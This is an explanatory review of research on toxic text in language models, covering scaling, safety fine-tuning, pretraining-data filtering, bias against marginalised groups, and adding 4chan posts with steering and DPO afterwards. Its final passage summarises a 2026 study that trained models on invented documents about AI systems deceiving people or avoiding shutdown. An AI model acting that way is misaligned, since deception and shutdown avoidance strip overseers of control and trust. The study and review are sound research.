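| 530 billion | 59% | 51% | 88% | 64.6% |

The largest model was more than 4,000 times the size of the smallest and much better at other tasks, but hardly more toxic. The researchers also paid people to rate 5,700 continuations from these models and from versions trained to be less toxic. The models' average human ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with their Perspective API scores.

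Wang and colleagues concluded that toxicity comes from the training data rather than from model size. But their base models were all trained on the same data, so comparing them rules out a large effect of size without measuring the effect of data. The comparison also doesn't contradict the Gopher result, because Gopher's upward trend was in average toxicity on toxic prompts, and its toxicity probabilities were fairly flat too.

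Larger models were harder to make less toxic. The researchers had each model write a large amount of text, kept the half that Perspective API scored as least toxic, and fine-tuned the model on it. Toxicity probability fell by 27 percentage points in the smallest model but by only 16 in the largest. Training the largest model for longer lowered its toxicity probability from 43% to 39%, but its average accuracy on other tasks fell from 62.6% to 58.8%. Developers who leave toxicity until after pretraining may therefore have more work to do on larger models.

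*PolygloToxicityPrompts* tested 62 models with prompts in 17 languages. Among base models from different families, it found almost no correlation between size and toxicity (0.015). Within the Pythia family, however, whose models share training data, average toxicity on English prompts rose from 0.210 at 70 million parameters to 0.312 at 1 billion and 0.323 at 2.8 billion. It then levelled off, reaching about 0.33 at 12 billion.

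Pythia's rise is harder to reconcile with the flat results from Wang and colleagues. The choice of measure doesn't fully explain the difference, because Pythia's chance of producing at least one toxic continuation also rose, from 0.375 to 0.493. Prompt length may partly explain it. The multilingual prompts averaged about 400 tokens, compared with half a sentence in RealToxicityPrompts, and a larger model can make better use of a long passage when continuing it in the same style. In both studies, though, size made little difference beyond a few billion parameters.

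### The effect of safety training

Fine-tuning made a clearer difference to toxicity than model size did. The multilingual study compared base models with models fine-tuned to follow instructions and models fine-tuned on judgements about which of two answers is better. The base models were the most toxic, by about 0.4 standard deviations. The two fine-tuned groups barely differed from each other, and the algorithm used to train on the judgements mattered little.

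Llama 2 shows the effect within a single model family. In German, English, Spanish and French, the 13-billion-parameter base model had an average toxicity of 0.298, while the chat version Meta made from it scored 0.076. That difference is nearly twice the increase from the smallest Pythia model to the largest, though the two comparisons cover different languages.

Fine-tuned models also followed the tone of the prompt less closely. The correlation between the toxicity of the prompt and that of the continuation was 0.65 for base models and 0.49 for models trained on judgements, and only 0.16 for the latter on highly toxic prompts. Fine-tuning can greatly weaken the tendency to continue toxic prompts with toxic text, which grew with model size in the Gopher family. The study didn't test recognition, but developers now use safety-trained assistants to label hate speech, so low toxicity in a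 model's output is a poor guide to how well it recognises toxicity.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons between model families have mostly measured generation alone. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) found similar average toxicity in proprietary models and open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 both had toxicity probabilities above 98% on toxic prompts, which is too close to the maximum to show a difference between them.

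*HarmProfile* (2026) compared many kinds of harmful text from 23 models. Some current models use only part of their weights for each token. The study found that the intensity of the harmful text was more closely related to the number of weights used for each token than to the total number. The total may be a better guide to how many harmful topics a model can write about. If toxicity follows the same pattern, a single figure for size is too crude for comparing current models.

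Two recent studies tested both generation and recognition, but not across model families trained on different data. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) measured toxic generation on RealToxicityPrompts and recognition on CivilComments, in differently trained versions of the same models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested whether models complied with harmful requests, such as one for help with a cyberattack, and whether they could identify such requests as harmful, which are different tasks from writing and recognising toxic text. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured both toxic generation and toxicity recognition across independently trained families, which leaves HELM's 2022 models as the broadest such comparison.

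## Filtering toxic text out of the training data

Researchers can isolate the effect of toxic training data by training the same model several times and changing only the data. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) did this in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* with 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each, and measured both how readily the models generated toxic text and how well they recognised it. Their results are the main causal evidence on whether the two abilities depend on the same text.

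### How the experiment worked

The researchers started from two public collections, C4 and the Pile. C4 consists of web pages, and the Gopher team also used it for a comparison model. The Pile combines 22 sources, including web pages, books, academic papers, computer code and court records. The researchers scored the documents with Perspective API and removed those above a threshold of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. The 0.95 filter removed 2.3% of C4, and the 0.3 filter removed 39.2%.

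The experiments also included two other filters. A bad-words filter removed every document containing a word from a public list of obscenities, whatever the context. An inverse filter removed the least toxic documents, those scoring below 0.06. The remaining 92.2% of C4 had a higher proportion of toxic text.

To test recognition, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples and measured its AUC on unseen ones. They did this separately for ToxiGen, Social Bias Frames (which covers offensive stereotypes) and two rounds of DynaHate (a hate speech collection designed to be hard for classifiers). Unlike the Gopher team's test, this one doesn't depend on a model's ability to use examples in a prompt. It also helps with the question Buckman's thesis left open, because every model learned from the same labelled examples. If those were enough on their own, filtering the pretraining data should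 have made no difference to recognition.

They tested generation on the base models, without fine-tuning. They measured toxicity probability on the toxic and non-toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, and the average share of toxic responses to a set of prompts mentioning gender, race or religion.

### Results on C4

The table gives the percentage change from the model trained on unfiltered C4.

| Filter | Data kept | Recognition | Generation |
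|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (removes scores below 0.06) | 92.2% | +1.4 | +15.6 |
| None | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.95 | 97.7% | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9 | −9.0 |
| 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2 | −52.1 |
| Bad words | 78.6% | −1.8 | −25.6 |

Each figure is an average over several tests. With the 0.5 filter, for example, toxicity probability fell from 84.6% to 65.2% on toxic prompts and from 41.8% to 30.0% on non-toxic ones. The toxic share on the identity prompts fell from 3.9% to 1.8%. These relative falls of 22.9%, 28.2% and 53.8% average 35.0%.

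Removing toxic text lowered both generation and recognition, and removing the least toxic text raised both. The labelled examples therefore didn't fully replace toxic text in pretraining, but they did replace most of it. With the 0.3 filter, the average AUC over the four recognition tests was 0.84, compared with 0.89 without filtering.

The bad-words filter had a worse trade-off than the 0.5 filter. Both removed similar amounts of C4 and reduced recognition of toxic text by the same amount, but the bad-words filter reduced toxic generation by about a quarter and the 0.5 filter by about a third.

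### Calculating the correlation

Longpre and colleagues give no correlation coefficient for these results, so the calculation here is not theirs. Call a model's change in recognition x and its change in generation y, and write x̄ and ȳ for the averages over all the models. The correlation is then:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The eight models include the unfiltered one, whose recognition and generation values are both zero. The averages are −1.325 for recognition and −16.24 for generation.

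The next step is to work out how far each model is from the two averages and multiply the two differences. The inverse-filter model is 2.725 above average in recognition and 31.84 above average in generation, which gives a product of 86.8. The 0.3 model is 3.875 below average in recognition and 35.86 below in generation. Both differences are negative, so their product is positive, at 139.0. All eight products are positive, because every model is either above average on both measures or below average on both. They add up to 275.9.

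The squared distances add up to 25.3 for recognition and 3,376.3 for generation. The correlation is therefore 275.9 / √(25.3 × 3,376.3) = 275.9 / 292.2 ≈ 0.94.

The correlation is still 0.93 without the two extreme models, which were trained with the inverse filter and the 0.3 filter. Across the seven models trained on filtered and unfiltered versions of the Pile, it is 0.92.

### What a correlation of 0.94 hides

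A correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, regardless of how steep the line is. If every recognition figure in the table were a tenth as large, the correlation would still be 0.94.

In this case, a 1% change in recognition went with a change of about 11% in generation, on average. The ratio was higher for moderate filtering. Going from no filter to the 0.5 threshold cut toxic generation by 35.0% and recognition by 1.8%, a ratio of about 19 to 1. Tightening the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 cut generation by another 17.1 points and recognition by another 3.4, a ratio of only 5 to 1. A developer could therefore make a model much less toxic with a small loss of recognition, provided the filter wasn't too strict.

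The loss looks smaller as a percentage of AUC than as an increase in ranking errors, because these classifiers made few errors to begin with and even a fairly large increase lowers AUC by only a small percentage. Averaged over the four tests, the unfiltered model ranked 11.1% of pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts wrongly. The 0.5 filter raised that to 12.7%, about one-seventh more errors, and the 0.3 filter raised it to 15.7%, about two-fifths more. The second increase would matter a good deal for a moderation service that handles millions of comments.

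Moving from the 0.5 filter to the 0.3 filter lowered AUC almost entirely on DynaHate, where it fell from 0.869 to 0.821 on one round and from 0.819 to 0.756 on the other. On Social Bias Frames and ToxiGen it fell by 0.004 or less. Pretraining on toxic text may matter most for detecting unusual or disguised abuse, which labelled examples are less likely to cover.

Toxic generation also correlates with abilities other than recognising toxicity. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned the C4 models to answer questions on other subjects, such as science and general knowledge. Average scores fell by 2.7% with the 0.3 filter and rose by 1.7% with the inverse filter. Over the seven models with an average score, the correlation between question answering and toxic generation is about 0.98, higher than for recognition. The Gopher models' reading scores have the same problem, although in that case many abilities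 improved together as the models grew, rather than declining together as the filter got stricter.

A stricter filter removes more text of every kind, which might explain the general decline. It can't explain every result, because the inverse filter also removed text and toxicity recognition went up. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) separated the effect of removing toxic text from the effect of removing text in general, using very small models. It reports that dropping every toxic sentence, 3.39% of the data, significantly reduced the models' social bias and slightly harmed their general performance. Dropping the same number of non-toxic sentences harmed performance similarly but reduced bias less. The study didn't measure toxicity recognition, but the same control would help there too.

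### Removing sources and low-quality text

If generation and recognition depended on exactly the same knowledge, they should also rise and fall together when developers change the data in other ways. Longpre and colleagues made two such changes, and the correlation was weaker for both. The correlations below use the same method as before.

| Change to the data | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
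| Toxicity filters on C4 | 8 | 0.94 |
| Toxicity filters on the Pile | 7 | 0.92 |
| Removing one group of sources from the Pile | 10 | 0.65 |
| Quality filters on C4 | 6 | 0.37 |

For the third row, the researchers divided the Pile into nine groups of sources and left out one group at a time. Leaving out books lowered recognition by 1.3% and toxic generation by 6.2%. Leaving out the large general web crawl, which made up more than a quarter of the data, lowered recognition by 1.9% but toxic generation by only 2.1%. Without Wikipedia, recognition fell slightly and toxic generation rose by 4.2%, probably because the remaining text was more toxic on average.

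The quality filters used a classifier that scores how closely a page resembles Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites. Removing the lowest-scoring pages raised toxic generation by 7.3% to 11.1%. It also raised recognition by up to 1.8%, though the mildest filter had almost no effect on recognition. One caption in the paper wrongly reverses the effect on recognition, but the figures are clear.

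Better-written training data can produce a more toxic model, because a quality filter can raise the proportion of toxic text. Longpre and colleagues found that documents with high toxicity scores also tended to score well for quality, and that books scored high on both. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied a similar quality filter to a sample of web pages. The filter kept 55% of the sentences they studied but 69% of those that toxicity filters had flagged, so the proportion of flagged sentences rose by about a quarter.

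That doesn't explain what happened when Longpre and colleagues reversed the quality filter, removing the best pages. Toxic generation rose by 9.7%, but recognition fell by 0.9%. The correlation is low largely because of this one model, and would be 0.71 without it. It is also the experiment's clearest case of the two abilities moving in opposite directions. A model can evidently become more toxic without becoming better at recognising toxicity, perhaps because it has lost text that would have helped it understand what it reads.

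The strictest quality filter also produced about as good a classifier as the inverse toxicity filter, with an average AUC of 0.903 compared with 0.901. It raised toxic generation less, by 9.6% compared with 15.6%, and slightly improved question answering. There are therefore other ways to improve recognition than increasing the proportion of toxic text.

### How much of this is noise?

The researchers trained each model only once because of the cost, so they have no repeated runs to show how much the results vary by chance. However, the model trained on unfiltered C4 appears with different scores in the toxicity-filter and quality-filter results, which happens to give some indication of this variation. Its AUC on Social Bias Frames is 0.912 in one set and 0.931 in the other, and on the third round of DynaHate it is 0.890 and 0.874. The differences mostly cancel out in the average, which is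 0.889 in one set and 0.888 in the other.

The toxic share on identity prompts also differs, at 3.9% and 3.4%. This difference alone would change the generation figure by about 4%. Changes of this size may therefore not be meaningful, and most of the changes from removing sources are no larger, so the correlation of 0.65 is rough. The reductions from toxicity filtering are much larger.

The benefit of the inverse filter is less certain. Its AUC of 0.932 on Social Bias Frames is well above one baseline (0.912) but only 0.001 above the other (0.931). On DynaHate it improves on both baselines, so the filter probably helps, though the benefit may be smaller than +1.4.

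Perspective API both selected the documents to remove and scored the models' output, so a filtered model could get a lower score partly by avoiding harmless topics that the API wrongly rates as toxic. An earlier DeepMind experiment gives better evidence on this because it also used human raters.

### The evidence that the Gopher team cited

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* mostly tests how well models write and predict text, but it includes one direct measurement of recognition.

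The researchers trained one 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4 and three more on filtered versions of it. The filters used thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, which kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. Toxicity probability on toxic prompts was 0.87 without filtering and 0.63, 0.56 and 0.41 with the three filters. Human raters also found the filtered models' output less toxic, so the improvement wasn't limited to Perspective API's scores.

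To measure recognition, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity. Its F1 score was 0.78 for the model trained on unfiltered data and 0.73 for the model trained with the strictest filter, which they called a modest drop. This is evidence that filtering can harm a classifier, but the strictest filter removed 78% of the documents, so the result is a poor guide to the effects of milder filters.

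The strictest filter also made the model weaker overall. The model's accuracy on a test of predicting the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, and it predicted web text only about as well as a model less than a third of its size trained on unfiltered data. The lower F1 score might therefore be due to this overall weakness rather than to less knowledge of toxic text.

Another result in the paper does suggest that filtering removes knowledge of toxic text in particular. The researchers measured loss, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. With the strictest filter, loss rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic ones. The correlation of 0.94 is weaker evidence, because it would look much the same if filtering damaged all abilities equally.

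The thresholds in the two experiments aren't comparable. Only 0.6% of the documents in DeepMind's version of C4 scored 0.5 or more, but the 0.5 filter used by Longpre and colleagues removed 24% of theirs. This is partly because DeepMind's version had already been through the bad-words filter, which Longpre and colleagues left out. A developer copying either result needs to know how much text the filter removed as well as its threshold.

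### Text about and by marginalised groups

Filters based on a toxicity classifier also repeat its mistakes. If the classifier gives high scores to harmless comments about gay people, the filter removes those comments, and the language model learns less about how people ordinarily talk about gay people.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* used Wikipedia sentences to test how filtering affects a model's ability to predict text about different groups. The unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414, but filtering raised the loss more for female actors. Among the ethnic groups tested, text about Hispanic Americans was the easiest for the unfiltered model to predict, but filtering raised the loss on that text the most.

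Filtering also widened the gap between dialects. The unfiltered model already had a higher loss on tweets in African American English (5.53) than on tweets in a dialect associated with white Americans (4.77). African American English makes up only about 0.07% of the documents in C4, so a filter that removes even a little of it leaves the model with very few examples.

These averages may understate the damage. The researchers proved that if a filter on a model's output accepts at least a proportion ε of texts, it can raise the average loss per token by at most −ln(ε)/n, where n is the text's length in tokens. For a filter that accepts half of all 100-token texts, the limit is about 0.007, which is tiny compared with a loss of 3.4. Such a filter could reject every text about female actors and hardly affect the average. The proof covers only filters on output, but the researchers think filters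 on training data raise a similar concern. So a small gap in loss is only weak evidence of fairness, even though a large gap is good evidence of bias.

Filtering also makes the remaining toxicity harder to measure. After strong filtering, human raters judged most of the outputs that Perspective API scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. Of the strictest model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Tweets in African American English, used as prompts, still produced more apparently toxic output than the other tweets did (toxicity probabilities of 0.22 and 0.14), but human raters found no clear difference.

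In a more recent audit of what filters remove, Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters on sentences that mention people with Wikipedia entries. The bad-words list used for C4 removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. Perspective API, with a threshold of 0.8, removed only 0.13% and 0.11%. Some of the gap between women and men comes from sexual content, as pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed.

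*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) studied web sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. Among these, the same bad-words list flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged a slightly smaller share of the sentences mentioning transgender people (3.5%) than of those mentioning cisgender people (5.7%). The choice of filter therefore affects which groups lose more of the text that mentions them.

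Two students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. That figure is not a general error rate, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. The two students also agreed with each other only moderately, and they were judging whether removing a sentence would do more harm than good, not whether it was toxic.

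Filters can also remove text that explains or opposes abuse. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) wrote short hateful statements and used a language model to calculate how likely each one was as a continuation of a given web page. They took a high probability as a sign that the page expressed similar views, and removed it. Models trained on the filtered data produced less toxic text. But human evaluators found that only 9.4% of the pages ranked highest for removal were harmful. Another 5.9% discussed hate without endorsing it or argued against it, compared with 0.8% of the pages the method would have kept. An article about why a phrase is racist may be especially useful for teaching a model to recognise racism, so losing such articles could hurt recognition disproportionately, though Ngo and colleagues did not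 test this.

The strictest filter used by Longpre and colleagues lowered the AUC for recognising toxic text only from 0.911 to 0.902 on ToxiGen, a dataset of sentences about minority groups. This is somewhat reassuring, but the figures are averages across groups and could hide a classifier that gives harmless text about one group too high a toxicity score.

### Should developers favour recognition?

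Longpre and colleagues advise developers to prioritise recognition over low toxicity during pretraining, because other methods can reduce toxic generation later. For models meant to work with toxic text, they recommend an inverse filter. Their advice is close to the Gopher team's position, and the new results support part of it, since filtering weakened recognition even after fine-tuning. But they did not fine-tune any models to be less toxic, so they rely on other people's work for the claim that later methods can reduce toxic generation.

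In their own results, the 0.9 filter removed 5% of C4, cut toxic generation by 9% and reduced recognition by 0.9%, which might be a reasonable compromise for a chatbot. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a set of openly released multilingual models, reports using a filter of about this strength, removing the 5% of documents in each language that its classifiers scored as most toxic. The two filters use different classifiers, so their effects may differ.

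The case for filtering toxic text out of the training data is strongest for open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own computers can check every reply before the user sees it. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can remove those checks or fine-tune the model to be toxic again. For this reason, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) argue in *Toxicity of the Commons* that safety work on open models has to begin with the training data. They still try to keep as much text as possible, by adding a warning to mildly toxic documents and rewriting the worst ones.

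Research on dangerous knowledge partly supports the argument. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological weapons before pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining could. Filtering did not reduce their unrelated abilities.

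Filtering may not work the same way for toxicity, and O'Brien and colleagues question whether it helps against every kind of harmful behaviour. Making a pathogen requires many specialised facts that a model can't easily guess if they are missing from its data, whereas an insult needs only ordinary words and some idea of what hurts people. The C4 model trained without any document scoring above 0.3 for toxicity still wrote at least one toxic continuation for 55% of the toxic prompts. Fine-tuning a filtered model on abuse would probably restore toxic behaviour faster than fine-tuning one on virology would restore the missing knowledge.

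Developers can also filter first, the reverse of the Gopher team's plan, and still get a good classifier. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that filtering is the safer choice while safeguards added after pretraining remain weak. It suggests that a company could give the public a filtered model and trusted users a more capable one, made by training the filtered model further on the missing text. According to the paper, this would be fairly cheap for the developer but still expensive for an attacker. The paper is about dangerous capabilities, but the same approach might work for toxicity, with the filtered model as the generator and the further-trained copy as the classifier.

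Recognition can also improve after pretraining. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) found that models fine-tuned to follow instructions were consistently better than their base models at telling toxic from non-toxic sentences in ToxiGen. If later training can both improve recognition and reduce toxic generation, the choice of pretraining data matters less for both. But the study didn't start from filtered models, so it is uncertain whether this training would make up for the recognition ability lost to filtering.

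Developers often filter training data and also fine-tune the model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automatic filtering of sexual and other unwanted content before pretraining, followed by separate safety training. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that safety-related data worked better when introduced at the start of pretraining, or a fifth of the way through, than when introduced later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as promising, especially for protecting open-weight models from tampering, but lists cost, errors and cultural bias as drawbacks.

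Most of these recent studies measured safety or general ability without testing how well the filtered models recognise toxic text. The 2025 experiments most relevant to both generating and recognising toxic text kept or added such text instead of removing it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) added posts from the forum 4chan, and *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* changed how a model learns from toxic documents. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) rewrote unsafe documents to explain the risks. Repeating the 2023 filtering experiment on a current model, with several runs for each filter and safety training afterwards, would show whether the loss of recognition persists in the finished model.

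## Adding 4chan posts to the training data of a small model

Longpre and colleagues filtered toxic text out of the pretraining data but didn't then train the models to be less toxic. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Kenneth Li and three colleagues at Harvard University instead added posts from 4chan, an anonymous and largely unrestricted forum, to the pretraining data of a small model, and then tried several ways of making the model less toxic. After this treatment, models pretrained on data with a moderate amount of 4chan wrote less toxic text than models pretrained on data with none.

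### Six mixtures of web pages and 4chan posts

The researchers trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from scratch. The clean text came from C4 and the toxic text from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and raised the proportion of 4chan text from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points, which increased the total from 20.1 billion tokens to 25.7 billion. They trained two models on each mixture, using different random seeds. They included 25% only to make sure that the best proportion fell inside the range, and don't recommend using that much.

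The amount of C4 was fixed, so a loss of clean text can't explain the results. But the models with more 4chan posts also saw more text in total. To account for this when measuring general ability, the researchers compared the models after the same number of tokens. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, was 31.2% without 4chan posts, 32.8% with 20% and 31.4% with 25%. The posts evidently did little harm, but guessing would score 25%, so these models had little ability to lose. The paper has no equal-token comparison for toxicity.

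Before any treatment, the results agreed with those of the filtering experiment. The model generated more toxic text as the proportion of 4chan text increased, up to 20%. Its recognition of toxic text, tested on ToxiGen sentences with four labelled examples in the prompt, improved over the whole range. Generation and recognition are therefore correlated whether developers add toxic text or remove it.

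### Why more toxic text might make toxicity easier to control

While a language model reads or writes, its internal activity at each token is a long list of numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with many dimensions. Earlier research suggests that models often represent a concept, or feature, as a direction in that space. A model with more features than dimensions can't place them all at right angles, so some directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It makes it hard to change one feature alone. For example, if the direction for toxicity overlaps with the direction for religion, suppressing toxicity also affects what the model writes about religion.

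Li and colleagues suspected that rare features are the most likely to share a direction with other features. A filtered collection such as C4 contains few toxic examples, so the model may represent toxicity along a direction that it mostly uses for something more common. More toxic examples should give toxicity its own direction, which later methods could suppress with fewer side effects.

They defined the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other feature:

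Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

Here vᵢ is a vector of length 1 in the direction of feature i, so each product is the cosine of the angle between two directions. An entanglement of 0 means the feature is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies on the same line as another one. The formula uses the absolute value because opposite directions also interfere.

Suppose a model has three features and two dimensions. If it spreads the features evenly, with 60 degrees between the lines, each has an entanglement of 0.5. It could instead put two features 30 degrees apart and the third at 75 degrees to both. The third then has an entanglement of only 0.26, but the other two have 0.87. In general, with N features in M dimensions, the largest entanglement can't be lower than √[(N − M) / ((N − 1)M)].

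To test whether rarity causes entanglement, the researchers trained a toy model with four layers and only four dimensions. Its data came from three rules, each cycling through the same four symbols in its own way. This gave 12 features, for which the formula sets a minimum entanglement of 0.43. The researchers made one rule rare, then increased its share of the data step by step, training the model ten times at each step. The rare rule's features were more entangled than the others at first, but as its share grew, their entanglement fell sharply towards the others' level of about 0.8.

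The toy experiment supports the idea, but toxicity isn't much like a cycle of symbols. The experiment's three rules were independent, whereas abuse on 4chan often targets particular groups, so a model could learn a direction that mixes toxicity with mentions of those groups. More posts of the same kind might strengthen that mixture.

### Probes in the trained models

The researchers used probes to study the Olmo models instead of calculating entanglement. Probes test how well a simple classifier can detect toxicity from a model's internal activity. The researchers trained one probe for each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each probe received its head's activity at the end of a ToxiGen sentence and predicted whether human raters had called the sentence toxic. The researchers held out a fifth of the 8,960 sentences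 to measure accuracy.

Probes were more accurate in the model trained on 25% 4chan text than in the one trained on C4 alone, by about 0.9 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18, p = 0.0002). The difference is small, but the 4chan model also had more heads with especially accurate probes, and steering uses those heads.

The p-value comes from comparing many heads in only two models, so it is good evidence that these two models differ but weaker evidence that 4chan text would have the same effect in another training run. Probe accuracy also doesn't measure entanglement, because a direction can separate toxic from harmless sentences well and still overlap with other features.

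The researchers also listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction and counted about 6 toxic ones for the clean model and 11 for the 4chan model. The clean model's list also included an ordinary word for gay people, and the 4chan model's list included ordinary words for Jewish people, so in both models the direction may still mix toxicity with identity.

### Steering and other treatments

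Researchers first developed inference-time intervention, a form of steering, to make models more truthful. Li and colleagues selected 30 attention heads whose probes were accurate. While the model was writing, they shifted the activity of those heads along the toxicity direction, away from toxic text. They used three strengths, without changing the model's weights.

They also tried a prompt that asked for respectful text, supervised fine-tuning on instructions and answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, making the better answer more probable and the worse one less so. Each model continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective API scored the output, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. The last columns give the loss on ordinary web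 text, where lower is better.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Polite prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
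| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The 10% model was more toxic on both sets of prompts without treatment and less toxic after every treatment. So the correlation that the Gopher team found holds for base models but can reverse later in training. Weak steering of the 10% model also gave a lower ToxiGen score than MEDA (22.0) and INST (19.0), two earlier methods that label toxic text during pretraining.

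The polite prompt is informative because it hardly affected loss. These two models are the same size and have similar general ability, unlike those in the Gopher and Anthropic experiments with such prompts. The one that recognised toxicity better responded more to the request to avoid it, as we would expect if recognition helps a model control what it writes.

The steering results need more care because the same nominal strength disrupted the 10% model more. Strong steering raised the clean model's loss by 0.28 and the 10% model's by 0.61. The typical probability of the correct next token fell from about 1 in 13 to about 1 in 18 for the clean model, and from 1 in 14 to 1 in 25 for the 10% model. Some of the 10% model's extra fall in toxicity therefore came with a loss of fluency. Perspective API can also give low toxicity scores to garbled text, as it did for the smallest Gopher models.

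Comparing the two models at a similar loss is fairer. The 10% model with medium steering had about the same loss (2.85) as the clean model with strong steering (2.88). At those settings, the 10% model was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). With weak steering, the 10% model was less toxic on both tests at almost the same loss, though the difference was much smaller on RealToxicityPrompts.

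The difference between the tests may come from the choice of data. The minority groups in ToxiGen are also common targets on the "politically incorrect" board. The paper's probes also used ToxiGen sentences, so a steering direction based on them would suit that test best.

The DPO results are better evidence for the main claim. They don't depend on probes, the two models finished with nearly the same loss, and the 10% model was much less toxic on both tests. Supervised fine-tuning left the two models only about two points apart. It reduced the 10% model's ToxiGen score by 11.9 points and the clean model's by 2.1, but the 10% model had started higher.

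The fine-tuning examples covered general instructions and code, and the preference data, UltraFeedback, is a general collection of judgements about answers. Neither targeted toxicity in particular, which may be why the training barely changed the clean model. A developer who trained both models specifically against toxicity might find a smaller gap between them.

### Why more 4chan text stopped helping

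After DPO, the ToxiGen score was 38.9 with no 4chan text, 33.9 at 5%, 27.5 at 10%, 26.9 at 15% and 29.3 at 20%. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% and then rose, but stayed below that of the model trained without 4chan text. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right amount by experiment instead of copying theirs.

The proposed mechanism does not fully explain this pattern. Recognition kept improving as the share of 4chan posts rose to 25%, and the 25% model had the better probes. If only a clearer internal representation of toxicity mattered, that model should have been the easiest to steer. The most likely explanation is that the tendency to write abuse also kept growing and eventually outweighed the benefit of the clearer representation.

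### Would the result hold for a larger model?

The experiment's small scale is a serious limitation. Each Olmo model trained on fewer than 26 billion tokens, whereas OLMo-2-1B, a later model of about the same size, trained on roughly 4 trillion. The explanation depends on toxic examples being rare, but even a small proportion of abuse in trillions of tokens of web text amounts to many examples. A large model might therefore form a clear direction for toxicity without 4chan data.

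The experiment also used only one toxic source. 4chan posts are shorter, more informal and more conversational than C4 text, and the researchers didn't train a comparison model on posts from a harmless forum. The DeepMind team had people rate the output in its filtering experiment, but these researchers didn't. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the style of the posts, the extra tokens or errors in Perspective API's scores.

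For moderation, the paper's main gap is that it tests only the base models' ability to recognise toxic text. Steering leaves the weights alone, so a developer could switch it off and use the same model as a classifier. Fine-tuning and DPO change the weights, and the paper doesn't show whether the less toxic models were still better at recognising toxicity. Being able to switch steering off is a drawback when the weights are public, because anyone can then run the more toxic base model.

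No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the 4chan experiment in a larger model. In the closest one, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of unwanted text. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and varied the text about AI systems in the data. In one version, about 1% of the data was invented documents in which AI systems behave badly, for example by deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. In multiple-choice tests, the base model trained on this data chose the bad action 51% of the time, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. After both models had the same fine-tuning and DPO, however, it chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model.

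Tice and colleagues suggest that the reversal may have the same cause as the one in the 4chan experiment. But they trained each version only once, and they report that this model seemed to improve during the last part of pretraining, even though they were still adding bad examples, so the reversal may have another cause. Good examples also worked far better than bad ones. After the later training, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model given documents about well-behaved AI systems made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

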